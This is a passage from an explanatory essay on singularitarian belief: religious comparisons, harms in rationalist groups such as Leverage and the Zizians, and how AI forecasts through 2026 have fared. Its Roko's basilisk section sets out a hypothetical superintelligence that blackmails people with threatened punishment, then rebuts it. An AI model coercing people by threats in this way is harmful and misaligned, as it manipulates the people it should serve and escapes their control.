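Bringsjord and his colleagues thought believers in the singularity compared badly with Christian philosophers such as Descartes and Leibniz, who had at least tried to prove that God exists. They did not conclude that the singularity will never happen.

Vinge replied that pure deduction is of little use outside mathematics. People who plan for new technology can rarely prove anything or run a decisive experiment, so they draw up several scenarios and watch for signs of each. Michael Anissimov, then at the Singularity Institute, attacked the example in the third step. He wrote that decades of cognitive science support the view that the brain is, in effect, a very large parallel computer, and that people have often wrongly claimed a special status for humans.

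A commenter in *Charlie Stross*, a LessWrong discussion that also covered the paper, made a simpler objection. If the arguments for the singularity are bad, critics should rebut them, but someone persuaded by a bad argument is mistaken rather than relying on faith. An uncertain premise makes the conclusion uncertain, as when Ana multiplied her three estimates and got 27%, but it doesn't require faith. Bringsjord's criticism does apply to anyone who treats the singularity as certain, or who would keep believing in it whatever the evidence.

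The believers' evidence has also improved since 2012. Bringsjord and his colleagues proposed their own test of progress, which was whether a computer could write a program when given a simple function in ordinary mathematical notation. Language models now do this routinely. A belief that can be checked against such tests is unlike a belief in miracles, though this result doesn't show that a singularity is coming.

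### How do believers answer?

The oldest reply is Yudkowsky's Principle of Ultratechnology, which held that anyone waiting for a mystical event was not a singularitarian. Yudkowsky is an atheist from an Orthodox Jewish family. When Scientific American asked if he was religious in any way, he answered that people who make a mistake should say "Oops" and move on, and that humanity should do the same about religion.

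Others reply that religious faith and singularitarianism are opposites. *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?* (Singularity Utopia, 2011) contrasts faith in supernatural powers with confidence in human ability. The difference is real, but confidence can become as uncritical as faith. A Facebook group called Singularity 2045 asked its supporters to send messages about the singularity to friends or strangers on the first day of every month, at 20:45 or earlier, and said that greater awareness would make the singularity happen sooner.

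Yudkowsky's wife at the time, Brienne, objected to the word "believe". She told Scientific American that being asked if she believed in the singularity was like being asked if she believed in robotic trucking. She confidently expected both driverless trucks and an intelligence explosion "if nothing really weird happens", but not every other idea that people associate with the word "singularity".

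People who work on AI use religious language, often as a joke. Balwit (2026), chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *Searching for God in Silicon Valley* that guests at Bay Area parties like to say AI researchers are "building God". She has met nobody who means it literally.

Geraci would say that a group can serve the functions of a religion without a god. Rationalists have some of what he looks for, including a shared moral purpose and the Secular Solstice, a yearly gathering with songs and speeches. But a football club with devoted fans is also partly religious by that standard, so resembling a religion doesn't show that the group's beliefs about AI are false. Calling rationalists a cult is a separate charge that needs its own evidence, because a group can control its members' lives without worshipping anything.

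### Who does worship AI?

In 2015 Anthony Levandowski, an engineer known for his work on self-driving cars, founded Way of the Future, a church in California. Its stated mission was to develop and promote "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". He registered it as a nonprofit religious corporation and led it without pay. The church taught that a superintelligence could count as a deity because it would be far more intelligent than people, and that worshipping it would help humans and machines live together peacefully.

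Observers were unsure whether the church was sincere, a parody or a way to save on taxes. Its funds stayed at about $170,000 from 2017 until Levandowski closed it in 2021 and gave the money to a civil-rights charity. He reopened it in 2023 and said "a couple thousand people" wanted a spiritual connection with AI through it.

Way of the Future adds worship to the belief in a coming superhuman AI. Levandowski and Yudkowsky both expect such an AI, but if Yudkowsky is right about how it would get its goals, worship would not change them.

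Other believers fit the singularity into a religion they already have. Members of the Mormon Transhumanist Association compare it to the Millennium, and compare longer lives and redesigned bodies to the transfiguration promised in their scriptures. Lincoln Cannon, one of the association's founders, accepts the comparison. In *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology* (2011), he writes that the singularity is not in itself a religion but is compatible with religious views.

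Religious believers are a minority among transhumanists. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, about a third of respondents described themselves as religious or spiritual, including 8% who were Christian. More than nine in ten respondents expected progress to come from human accomplishment rather than divine intervention.

The atheist rabbi Sherwin Wine, who taught the humanist chaplain Greg Epstein, liked to say that there is no God but that he had never ruled out a future one. Epstein says in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* that the technology industry already has its deities, moral codes and threats of damnation. *Religion And Rogue AI* (2026), a post on a Patheos blog about religion, warns less of machines rebelling than of the risk that people will "treat the work of their hands as divine", which they could do with an ordinary chatbot,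 long before anyone builds a superintelligence.

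## Has the belief harmed people in the rationalist community?

The belief has frightened some members and probably helped a few small groups go badly wrong. But those groups also had strange ideas that most singularitarians have never held, and many of their members relied on the group for work, housing and friends. Nobody knows whether rationalists are harmed more often than similar people.

### Roko's basilisk

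On 23 July 2010 the LessWrong user Roko Mijic described a future superintelligence that is otherwise kind but punishes people who knew it might exist and didn't work to create it. The idea is called Roko's basilisk, after the mythical creature that kills anyone who looks into its eyes. The name fits because only people who have heard of this AI would be in danger from it.

An ordinary threat works because the person making it can carry it out later. The basilisk doesn't exist yet, and once it does, punishing people can't make it arrive sooner. To solve this problem, Roko used Yudkowsky's work on decision theory, the study of how to choose well. That work draws on a puzzle called Newcomb's problem.

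In the puzzle, a predictor with a nearly perfect record puts two boxes in front of Ana. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1 million if the predictor expected her to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Since the predictor has already filled the boxes, taking both always brings $1,000 more than taking one. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take one box get $990,000 on average and people who take both get $11,000. Philosophers disagree about what Ana should do. Under Yudkowsky's "timeless" decision theory, she should take one box. Roughly, she should choose as if her choice also settled every accurate prediction of it, including those already made.

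Roko applied this to the AI, with living people as the predictors:

1. A good superintelligence would save many lives, so it would want people to have built it as early as possible.
2. People today can try to predict how it will treat them.
3. If they predict that it will punish those who didn't help, some will work harder and it will arrive sooner.
4. An AI that follows timeless decision theory chooses as if it were also settling those predictions. It may therefore decide to punish, even though by then the punishment changes nothing.
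5. It would punish only people who had thought of this, since the threat could not have influenced anyone else. If they had died, it could punish simulated copies of them.
6. So anyone who has read the argument now has a reason to help build the AI.

Decision theorists have several good reasons to reject this argument. Those who would take both boxes reject step 4, because an AI that already exists gains nothing by punishing anyone. Those who would take one box can object that the predictor in the puzzle is hardly ever wrong, whereas people can't predict a superintelligence's decisions nearly that well. Whether people were frightened wouldn't depend on what the AI later did, so it could skip the punishment and lose nothing. Yudkowsky argued both that a friendly AI would have no incentive to punish and that humans lack the knowledge such blackmail requires.

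A threat is also useless against people who ignore it, so anyone who worries about the basilisk can remove its motive by refusing to give in. Roko described only one of many possible AIs. LessWrong users invented rival AIs that would prevent the basilisk from existing, and one could just as easily imagine an AI that punishes people for helping the basilisk. Nobody has grounds for thinking one of these threats is more likely than the other.

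Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject from LessWrong for five years. He thought the argument failed, but Roko had mentioned someone having nightmares about it, and Yudkowsky didn't want other readers to obsess over it. He also worried that somebody might find a version that worked. The ban instead made the basilisk far more famous and let outsiders assume the whole community believed in it.

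The basilisk distressed some readers. Roko later wished he had never learned about any of these ideas. In LessWrong's 2016 survey, about a fifth of those who answered said the basilisk had made them anxious at some point, but more than half of them also said they worry about everything. Gwern, a prominent user, said that only a few members took it very seriously and complained that critics who described its victims never knew any.

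### Leverage Research, MIRI and CFAR

Leverage Research, a Bay Area organisation with close ties to the rationalists, tried to build a complete theory of psychology. Staff drew charts of how a person's goals and beliefs fitted together, and practised "belief reporting", in which people resolved to tell the truth and then said what they believed.

*Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Brennan's August 2025 article in the magazine Asterisk, draws on interviews with ten people who had links to Leverage and similar groups. Brennan is a rationalist who interviewed their own exes and the father of their child's best friend, among others. Because of these ties, the interviewees spoke frankly, but Brennan was not a detached observer. Outsiders can't check most of the accounts because the speakers are anonymous.

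The interviewees said some staff harmed themselves by trying to live up to an oversimplified model of the mind. Someone who was briefly annoyed with their partner might report not loving them, and then end the relationship. "Debugging" sessions could last six hours, and some of the trainers who ran them had panic attacks from sessions of their own. Staff also came to think that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions. They called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor, but many later took the occult seriously. By the end, staff had to work around colleagues' beliefs about magic to decide who would fetch the groceries, and rival factions fought each other with rituals.

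Former members told Brennan that no single person was to blame and that some research groups stayed basically normal. In October 2021, Zoe Curzi, who had worked at Leverage, published an account of lasting psychological harm. Leverage's founder, Geoff Anders, responded with a letter expressing sympathy for people with bad experiences and promising more openness.

Days after Curzi's account appeared, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor wrote on LessWrong that much the same had happened around MIRI, where she had worked, and CFAR. She described secrecy, fear of imminent disaster and her own breakdown. Some readers who knew the people involved recognised the pressure she described, while others thought drugs and a circle of friends outside MIRI were more important causes.

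*Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan 2026), a long essay critical of the community, mentions former participants who describe psychological workshops as coercive. Brennan thinks CFAR sometimes blurred the line between teaching, managing staff and therapy, but never nearly as much as Leverage did. CFAR usually tested a new technique on outside volunteers for about an hour, and dropped it if people didn't seem happier and better off.

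### The Zizians

The Zizians are a loose group named after Ziz LaSota, a blogger on the edge of the Bay Area community. They combined rationalist ideas with anarchism, veganism and a theory that the two halves of a brain can have different genders and conflicting interests. The members don't use the name or accept that they have a leader, and LaSota's lawyers deny that she and her friends formed a cult.

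The group broke with the rationalist organisations after accusing them of discriminating against transgender people, misusing donations to pay off someone who had made an accusation of sexual misconduct, and ignoring animals in their plans for Friendly AI. In November 2019 police arrested LaSota and three others at a protest outside a CFAR retreat in California.

The authorities have since linked the group to six deaths.

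| Date | Place | Who died | Accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Vallejo, California | A member of the group | Members attacked their landlord, Curtis Lind, who survived |
| 31 December 2022 | Chester Heights, Pennsylvania | Rita and Richard Zajko | Their daughter Michelle took part in killing them |
| January 2025 | Vallejo, California | Curtis Lind | Maximilian Snyder murdered Lind, the main witness to the 2022 attack |
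| 20 January 2025 | Coventry, Vermont | David Maland, a US Border Patrol agent, and a member of the group | Teresa Youngblut murdered Maland after a traffic stop, with a gun that Michelle Zajko provided |

Youngblut has pleaded not guilty and could face the death penalty. In July, her lawyer complained that he had waited 18 months for the government's evidence and received little of it, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* (2026). He feared that recordings on officers' personal phones might disappear. Keays (2026) reported in *‘Substantial concerns’* that the defence also saw "reasons to question the accuracy and forthrightness" of the official accounts of the shooting. On 28 September, the judge held the first hearing in more than a year, said she would supervise the sharing of evidence and set another hearing for 23 November,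 according to Keays (2026) in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*.

In June 2026, Pennsylvania prosecutors charged Michelle Zajko with murdering her parents, according to ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026). The prosecutors believe she did not act alone. She denies any involvement and has suggested in court filings that her father may have killed her mother and then himself.

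ABC News listed several charges against LaSota, none of them for a killing. She faced state charges in Maryland of trespassing and illegally possessing guns and drugs, and a federal charge of possessing a gun as a fugitive. Police in Pennsylvania had earlier charged her with obstructing the investigation into the Zajkos' deaths. *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) reported in November that LaSota would defend herself in the federal case.

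The accused are legally presumed innocent until convicted, so these accusations aren't yet proof of what the group's ideas led anyone to do.

### What part did the belief play?

Many academics who study abusive groups treat the members' beliefs as an excuse and look for the real cause in threats, isolation or lack of sleep. Most of Brennan's interviewees thought instead that the beliefs were the core of the problem, though isolation made things worse.

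In the Zizians' case, Brennan blames an obscure version of decision theory under which a person should always escalate when threatened. If everybody knows that Ana will fight any threat, whatever the consequences, nobody gains by threatening her. But if Ben doesn't know this and threatens to sue her over $100, her policy commits her to a ruinous fight. Like the basilisk, Ana's policy can influence only people who predict it correctly, so it wouldn't deter a police officer at a traffic stop who knows nothing about the driver's decision theory.

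Brennan's evidence is that members argued for this theory long before any violence, and that Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog. If Snyder did kill Lind, LaSota could hardly have controlled him by isolating him or depriving him of sleep. But a wish to silence a witness would also explain the killing, even if decision theory played no part. Brennan admits that claims about the group's inner life are speculative, yet treats some of the accusations as fact.

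The singularitarian belief probably mattered more by raising the stakes, since neither the rule about escalating nor Leverage's demons follows from expecting a superintelligence. Someone who thinks AI may soon kill everyone can find it hard to care about becoming a nurse or a novelist, but many such people lack the skills for AI safety research. If they think their depression or procrastination is keeping them from preventing human extinction, they have a strong reason to try anything that might cure it, including ten-hour conversations about their own minds.

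High stakes can also make members feel like heroes and make small disputes seem enormous. One person close to the Zizians told Brennan that people who think this way may treat a gunfight with the police as no stranger than an argument about the dishes. LaSota wrote on her blog that she had begun to expect unfriendly AIs to torture her if she kept trying to save the world, which reverses Roko's threat. Anna Salamon, who runs CFAR, said that expecting AI to bring either utopia or death is already "a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics".

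People can also believe the stakes are large for reasons unrelated to AI. Former members of Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, accuse its leader of abuse. He persuaded some followers that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed. Expected-value reasoning then made almost any sacrifice to cure him seem worthwhile.

Brennan also blames two habits that rationalists admire. One is taking ideas seriously, which means acting on everything that follows from a belief. The other is agency, or pursuing goals even by unusual means. Together they make a mistaken theory much more dangerous than it would be if people only discussed it. Taylor added that some rationalists reject the usual experts and then let someone else in the community do their thinking.

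But people can hold the same belief and do well. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined Benton House, an early rationalist group house. On tired mornings he told himself that the future of the universe depended on his getting up and learning to program. He learned to drive, found a programming job and became less depressed. He now donates to AI safety and global health. Blume thinks nobody could keep up that intensity forever, but his belief in the cause helped him recover.

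Blume's housemates played games and learned practical skills, while members of the troubled groups spent much of their time analysing one another. One interviewee recalled tense ten-hour discussions of whether eating the last chip meant that someone intended to let down their comrades. Inside Leverage, too, a team that launched a cryptocurrency stayed healthier than the teams that spent their days on psychological debugging. People rarely discover that they are wrong through long conversations about hidden motives, as they can when a product launch fails.

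Dependence on one organisation is another strong explanation. Leverage's researchers lived together and mostly dated one another, and the organisation provided their meals and transport and handled their post. When debugging brought on a crisis, Leverage looked after them. Some who left could hardly cope on their own. Research groups also kept their work secret from one another, so the healthier ones couldn't restrain the others. Brennan thinks the wider community made this worse, because Leverage's staff had to defend their employer at parties and began to stay away.

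Drugs and mental illness can cause paranoia without any theory about AI. One Black Lotus member said they were coerced into taking drugs, and many people in the troubled groups were already ill, traumatised or close to homeless. Some were transgender people whose families had cut them off. Brennan thinks the Sequences attract people in desperate situations by seeming to promise that better thinking will solve all their problems. If so, some of the suffering came before the belief. But illness doesn't explain why Blume got better after finding a house that helped him become independent, while others got worse in groups that were hard to leave.

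Brennan's advice would help under most of these explanations. Brennan advises people to keep their work, housing and therapy separate, have friends outside the community, and distrust any long argument that it is acceptable to hurt someone. Brennan also wants rationalists to stop treating people who can't work in AI safety as if their lives were pointless.

Fear of the future is a less dramatic harm but probably a much more common one. At the rationalists' winter solstice ceremony in Berkeley in December 2025, the organiser's voice broke as he told nearly 500 people that he didn't think "we're gonna make it". According to Duncan, the organiser had worried that the ceremony no longer helped people face extinction in a healthy way, and the evening included an aftercare gathering round a fire. Whether such fear counts against the belief depends partly on whether the danger is real. An accurate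 diagnosis of a serious illness also causes distress, but few people would call it harmful if it gave the patient a chance to act.

### Are rationalists at greater risk than other people?

One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, only "more interestingly dysfunctional". Abuse and murder happen everywhere, but people talk about them more when they involve an unusual philosophy.

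To calculate a rate of violence, we need to know how many members the community has as well as how many cases there were. Suppose five members kill someone over ten years. If the community has 1,000 members, that is 50 killers per 100,000 people a year. If it has 50,000 members, the rate is one per 100,000. Over the past decade, the United States has had roughly four to seven killings per 100,000 people a year, so the community could look far more or far less violent than the country, depending on its size.

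Estimates of the rationalist community's size vary at least this much. Recent surveys reached from a few hundred LessWrong users to about 3,000 of Scott Alexander's readers who felt at least partly rationalist. Many others read the blogs but never fill in a survey. It is also unclear whether to count the Zizians, who had broken with the community years before the first death.

All six deaths involve one group, so they are closer to one event than to six. Suppose violent splinter groups form at random and a community has had one in 15 years. If the long-run average were one every 150 years, the chance of seeing at least one in 15 years would be about 10%. If it were one every five years, the chance of seeing no more than one would be 20%. The record is therefore consistent with rates that differ by a factor of 30.

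Reporters also chose to cover this community partly because of the killings. Among a thousand small subcultures, a few will have a violent splinter group by chance alone, and those few will get most of the attention. A fair comparison would require asking the same questions of former members of rationalist groups, start-ups, churches and other close-knit Bay Area scenes, matched for age, income and previous illness.

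## How have singularitarian predictions fared?

The predicted dates that have already passed were too early. But in the past few years, people who expect a singularity have forecast AI's abilities better than most experts have. As of December 2026, AI can do some intellectual work that the best human minds had tried and failed to do, and it is probably speeding up AI research at at least one leading company. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and the economy has changed much less than AI has.

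### Which dates have passed?

The table lists the best-known dated predictions. The most recent, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), describes how AI might develop from 2025 to the end of 2027.

| Who and when | Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | It was "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century | Missed |
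| Vinge, 1993 | "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030" | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 1998 | With a "Manhattan Project" and enough computing power, he could have an AI with superhuman scientific abilities within five years, or in about ten with much less computing power | He never got the resources, and nobody else built one by 2008 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Superhuman AI in the first third of the twenty-first century | Open until 2033 |
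| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity around 2045 | Open |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025 | AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027 | Open |

Good's prediction was wrong by at least a quarter of a century. This barely weakens his argument for an intelligence explosion, which is about what would happen after people built the first ultraintelligent machine, not when they would build it.

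Vinge gave two deadlines for greater-than-human intelligence. He first expected it within thirty years, by 2023. He then noted that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so he committed himself to a range of 2005 to 2030. The first deadline has passed without it, and the second is four years away.

He also predicted that if no singularity was coming, engineers would fail to automate the design of better hardware, and hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. Computing kept getting cheaper instead, which is modest evidence in his favour. But he thought true technological unemployment would arrive as the singularity approached, and so far it has not.

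Yudkowsky's prediction depended on conditions that nobody met, so it is hard to judge. But companies with far more money than he had have worked on the problem for more than a decade without solving it, so his estimate of five years was almost certainly too short.

Most open predictions will come true or fail by 2033. People may still disagree about whether some of them came true, because there is no agreed test for "human-level" AI. For example, an AI could outdo every mathematician but run an office worse than an ordinary office manager.

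### What can AI do in December 2026?

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed and was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Independent checkers have confirmed the proof. Williams thinks it might be the most important advance in mathematics in a century.

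AI has solved two of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. The first, solved in September, concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

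AI has made similar progress in software. This year it found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in widely used programs. According to Williams, the length of software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a person, has doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every three to four months since 2024. The newer rate means that task length grows eightfold to sixteenfold in a year, compared with roughly threefold at the older rate.

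These results support the claim that people can build very capable AI, and soon. They are much weaker evidence of a self-accelerating loop, because a theorem about prime numbers doesn't make the next AI smarter. They also don't show that AI has transformed society, since the Riemann hypothesis affects few people's lives. The systems that produced them fall short of superintelligence, which would have to excel even at tasks whose answers are hard to check.

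### Did forecasters expect too much or too little?

Most forecasters expected much slower progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem like the Millennium problems was about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or help substantially, by 2040. Todd himself had put the chance of a solution by December 2027 at 7%. In July 2025, AI got a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025 in a 2022 tournament.

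In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with the results. He looked at superforecasters, AI experts, company leaders, the general public and himself. Some of his comparisons were:

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
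| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that people do with AI's help, by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd's suggested rule of thumb is to expect something in six to 18 months when the leader of an AI company says it will happen in six.

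He attributes his errors partly to the rate of progress he assumed. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster rate would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old and new rates. He also misjudged how test scores rise. On hard tests, a rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, so an AI with a low score can pass soon after.

Todd's comparison is limited because it relies heavily on revenue and on benchmarks, which companies try hard to beat. The results also tend to move together, since one good model can raise several scores at once, so the five underestimates are weaker evidence than five independent ones would be.

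*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, is much less flattering to the optimists. By August the site had settled five high-profile predictions and marked only the Olympiad medal as a hit. The four misses included Elon Musk's prediction of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site and Todd may partly be describing the same record. A prediction that comes true a year late counts as a miss on the site but as a small error when measuring the pace of progress, though Musk's is still false a year later.

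Forecasters predicted AI's effects on society much better than they predicted how fast its abilities would improve, which they got wrong. Todd and most others expected no large effect on economic output or employment within 18 months, and he finds that there has been none.

### What do expert panels expect now?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, conducted between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The survey asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. To qualify, a commercial AI system must outperform professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

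The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, experts gave a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave a median year of 2047.

The assumption makes the dates look earlier than they are. If the chance of it happening this century is 80%, the chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and the chance by 2065 is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. By the experts' estimates, the chance would then reach 50% in the late 2050s, decades after Kurzweil's date of 2029.

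The panel's short-term forecasts already looked too slow before the survey closed. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80% of the time, up from 1.5-hour tasks when the survey began. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This is a reason to suspect that the panel's longer-term forecasts are also too slow, though AI could improve quickly at software tasks and still take decades to master every office job.

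The institute also asked how much AI would matter by 2040, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture; and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Experts on average gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. They therefore consider level 10, the change singularitarians expect, unlikely by 2040 but not absurd. The average forecast rose among experts and superforecasters who had also answered nine months earlier, with the larger rise among superforecasters.

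### How accurate has "AI 2027" been?

Kokotajlo and colleagues filled their scenario with numbers, which makes it unusually easy to check. They chose 2027 because they thought it was the most likely single year for AGI to arrive, but their median dates were somewhat later because they put more than half of the total probability on the years after 2027.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as they had predicted. They had expected a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the $18 billion they had predicted. They judged most of their descriptions accurate, including their description of AI agents as impressive in theory but unreliable in practice.

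At 65% of the predicted speed, events predicted for 21 months after publication would happen after 32 months. The progression from automated coding to superintelligence would then start in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. By August 2026, new data had raised the estimated speed to between 70% and 90%. The forecasters graded their own predictions, but they published the predictions and results they based the grades on.

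Their forecast dates have moved both earlier and later. An "automated coder" in the table is an AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A "superhuman AI researcher" is a harder milestone. It is an AI so good that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The more recent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026).

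| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2027 the most likely year, with later medians |
| February 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo 2029, Lifland early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo November 2027, Halstead January 2029, Lifland January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All of them think it will probably arrive in 2027 |

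In August, Lifland put an 80% chance on the automated coder arriving between June 2027 and October 2070, with the rest split evenly between earlier and later. Less than three months later, mainly because of a single report about Anthropic, he expected a harder milestone to arrive more than two years before his earlier median for the automated coder.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on an 11-week study of the company. The evaluator's staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined staffing, AI use, computing used for training, and the test scores of released and unreleased models. They took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), although Anthropic let them use its models for free.

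METR found that Anthropic's scores on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change. METR guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025.

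This is the most direct evidence so far for the self-accelerating loop, but outsiders cannot check much of it because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help competitors. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests. It fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. The tests consist mainly of well-defined tasks, so progress on messier work may have been slower.

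Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks the doubling implies an enormous change in how people work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

1. AI improves through larger training runs and through better methods. If each normally supplies half of the progress and only the methods speed up, they must improve three times as fast for the total to double, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. To allow for uncertainty, she uses a range of two to three times.
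2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and computing power stays the same, researchers must get through the square of that amount of work, or four to nine times as much.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner. Keeping up the new pace for months takes still more work, perhaps ten times the old amount.

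She compares this to a researcher who lives through ten days for every day that passes for everyone else. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. But the calculation magnifies any error in its starting point. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, methods need to improve 1.8 times as fast, and the first two steps give 3.2 times as much work instead of nine times.

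Other estimates of how much AI helps were also much lower only months ago. A METR study published in February measured a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. In August Kokotajlo estimated a speed-up of about two times for programmers at leading companies. If Cotra is right, either the speed-up grew extremely fast in the autumn or those estimates were far too low.

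In the November update, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They then used several methods to forecast the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
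| Extend the growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much speed-up each point of ability brings | July or December 2027 |
| Run their own model and keep only the outcomes that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that an AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. All these forecasts apply only if nobody deliberately slows development much.

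The methods agree quite closely, but most use data from Anthropic, and the last depends directly on METR's estimate. If that estimate is too high, several of the dates will be too early. A result so unlikely under their model could mean that the model was wrong, as they concluded, or that some of the measured acceleration was not real.

In the growth model, an intelligence explosion happens only if each doubling of ability comes sooner than the last, so a lasting doubling of speed would not be one either. The important evidence will be whether the figure of 1.9 keeps rising. METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, and Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within that time.

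### Why might society change slowly anyway?

The best current case for slower change comes from people who accept that AI is improving fast. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called AI a "normal" technology, meaning one like electricity or the internet. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue that people and organisations will change much more slowly than AI, and that this will set the pace of the transformation.

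Medicine is their main example. Suppose researchers need four years to discover a drug and eight to test it on patients. If AI cuts the discovery to a week, the drug still takes eight years, which saves only a third of the time. Kapoor and colleagues think many sceptics stop there, when they should ask how to speed up the testing, for example by doing more of it in computer simulations. To get most of the benefit, people would have to reform their institutions, which a smarter AI would not do for them.

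Their argument about medicine addresses the claim that AI will transform society. They also have evidence that the loop is not nearly complete. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's work on tasks with easily checked answers and its work on open-ended ones. When AI agents tried to do open-ended AI research and write it up, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. If an AI can do only the checkable parts of research, people will still have to choose the questions and notice when a result is uninteresting.

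Williams, a philosopher who sympathises with this kind of scepticism, separates the direction of the change believers predict from its speed. He starts out thinking their predictions unlikely, because changes as large and fast as they expect have never happened before. But he thinks the best sceptical arguments show at most that the self-improvement loop will be slower, superintelligence less powerful and more uneven, and the transformation more gradual, not that believers are wrong about the direction. He adds that none of these arguments is decisive, so governments should take seriously the possibility that the believers are right about speed too.

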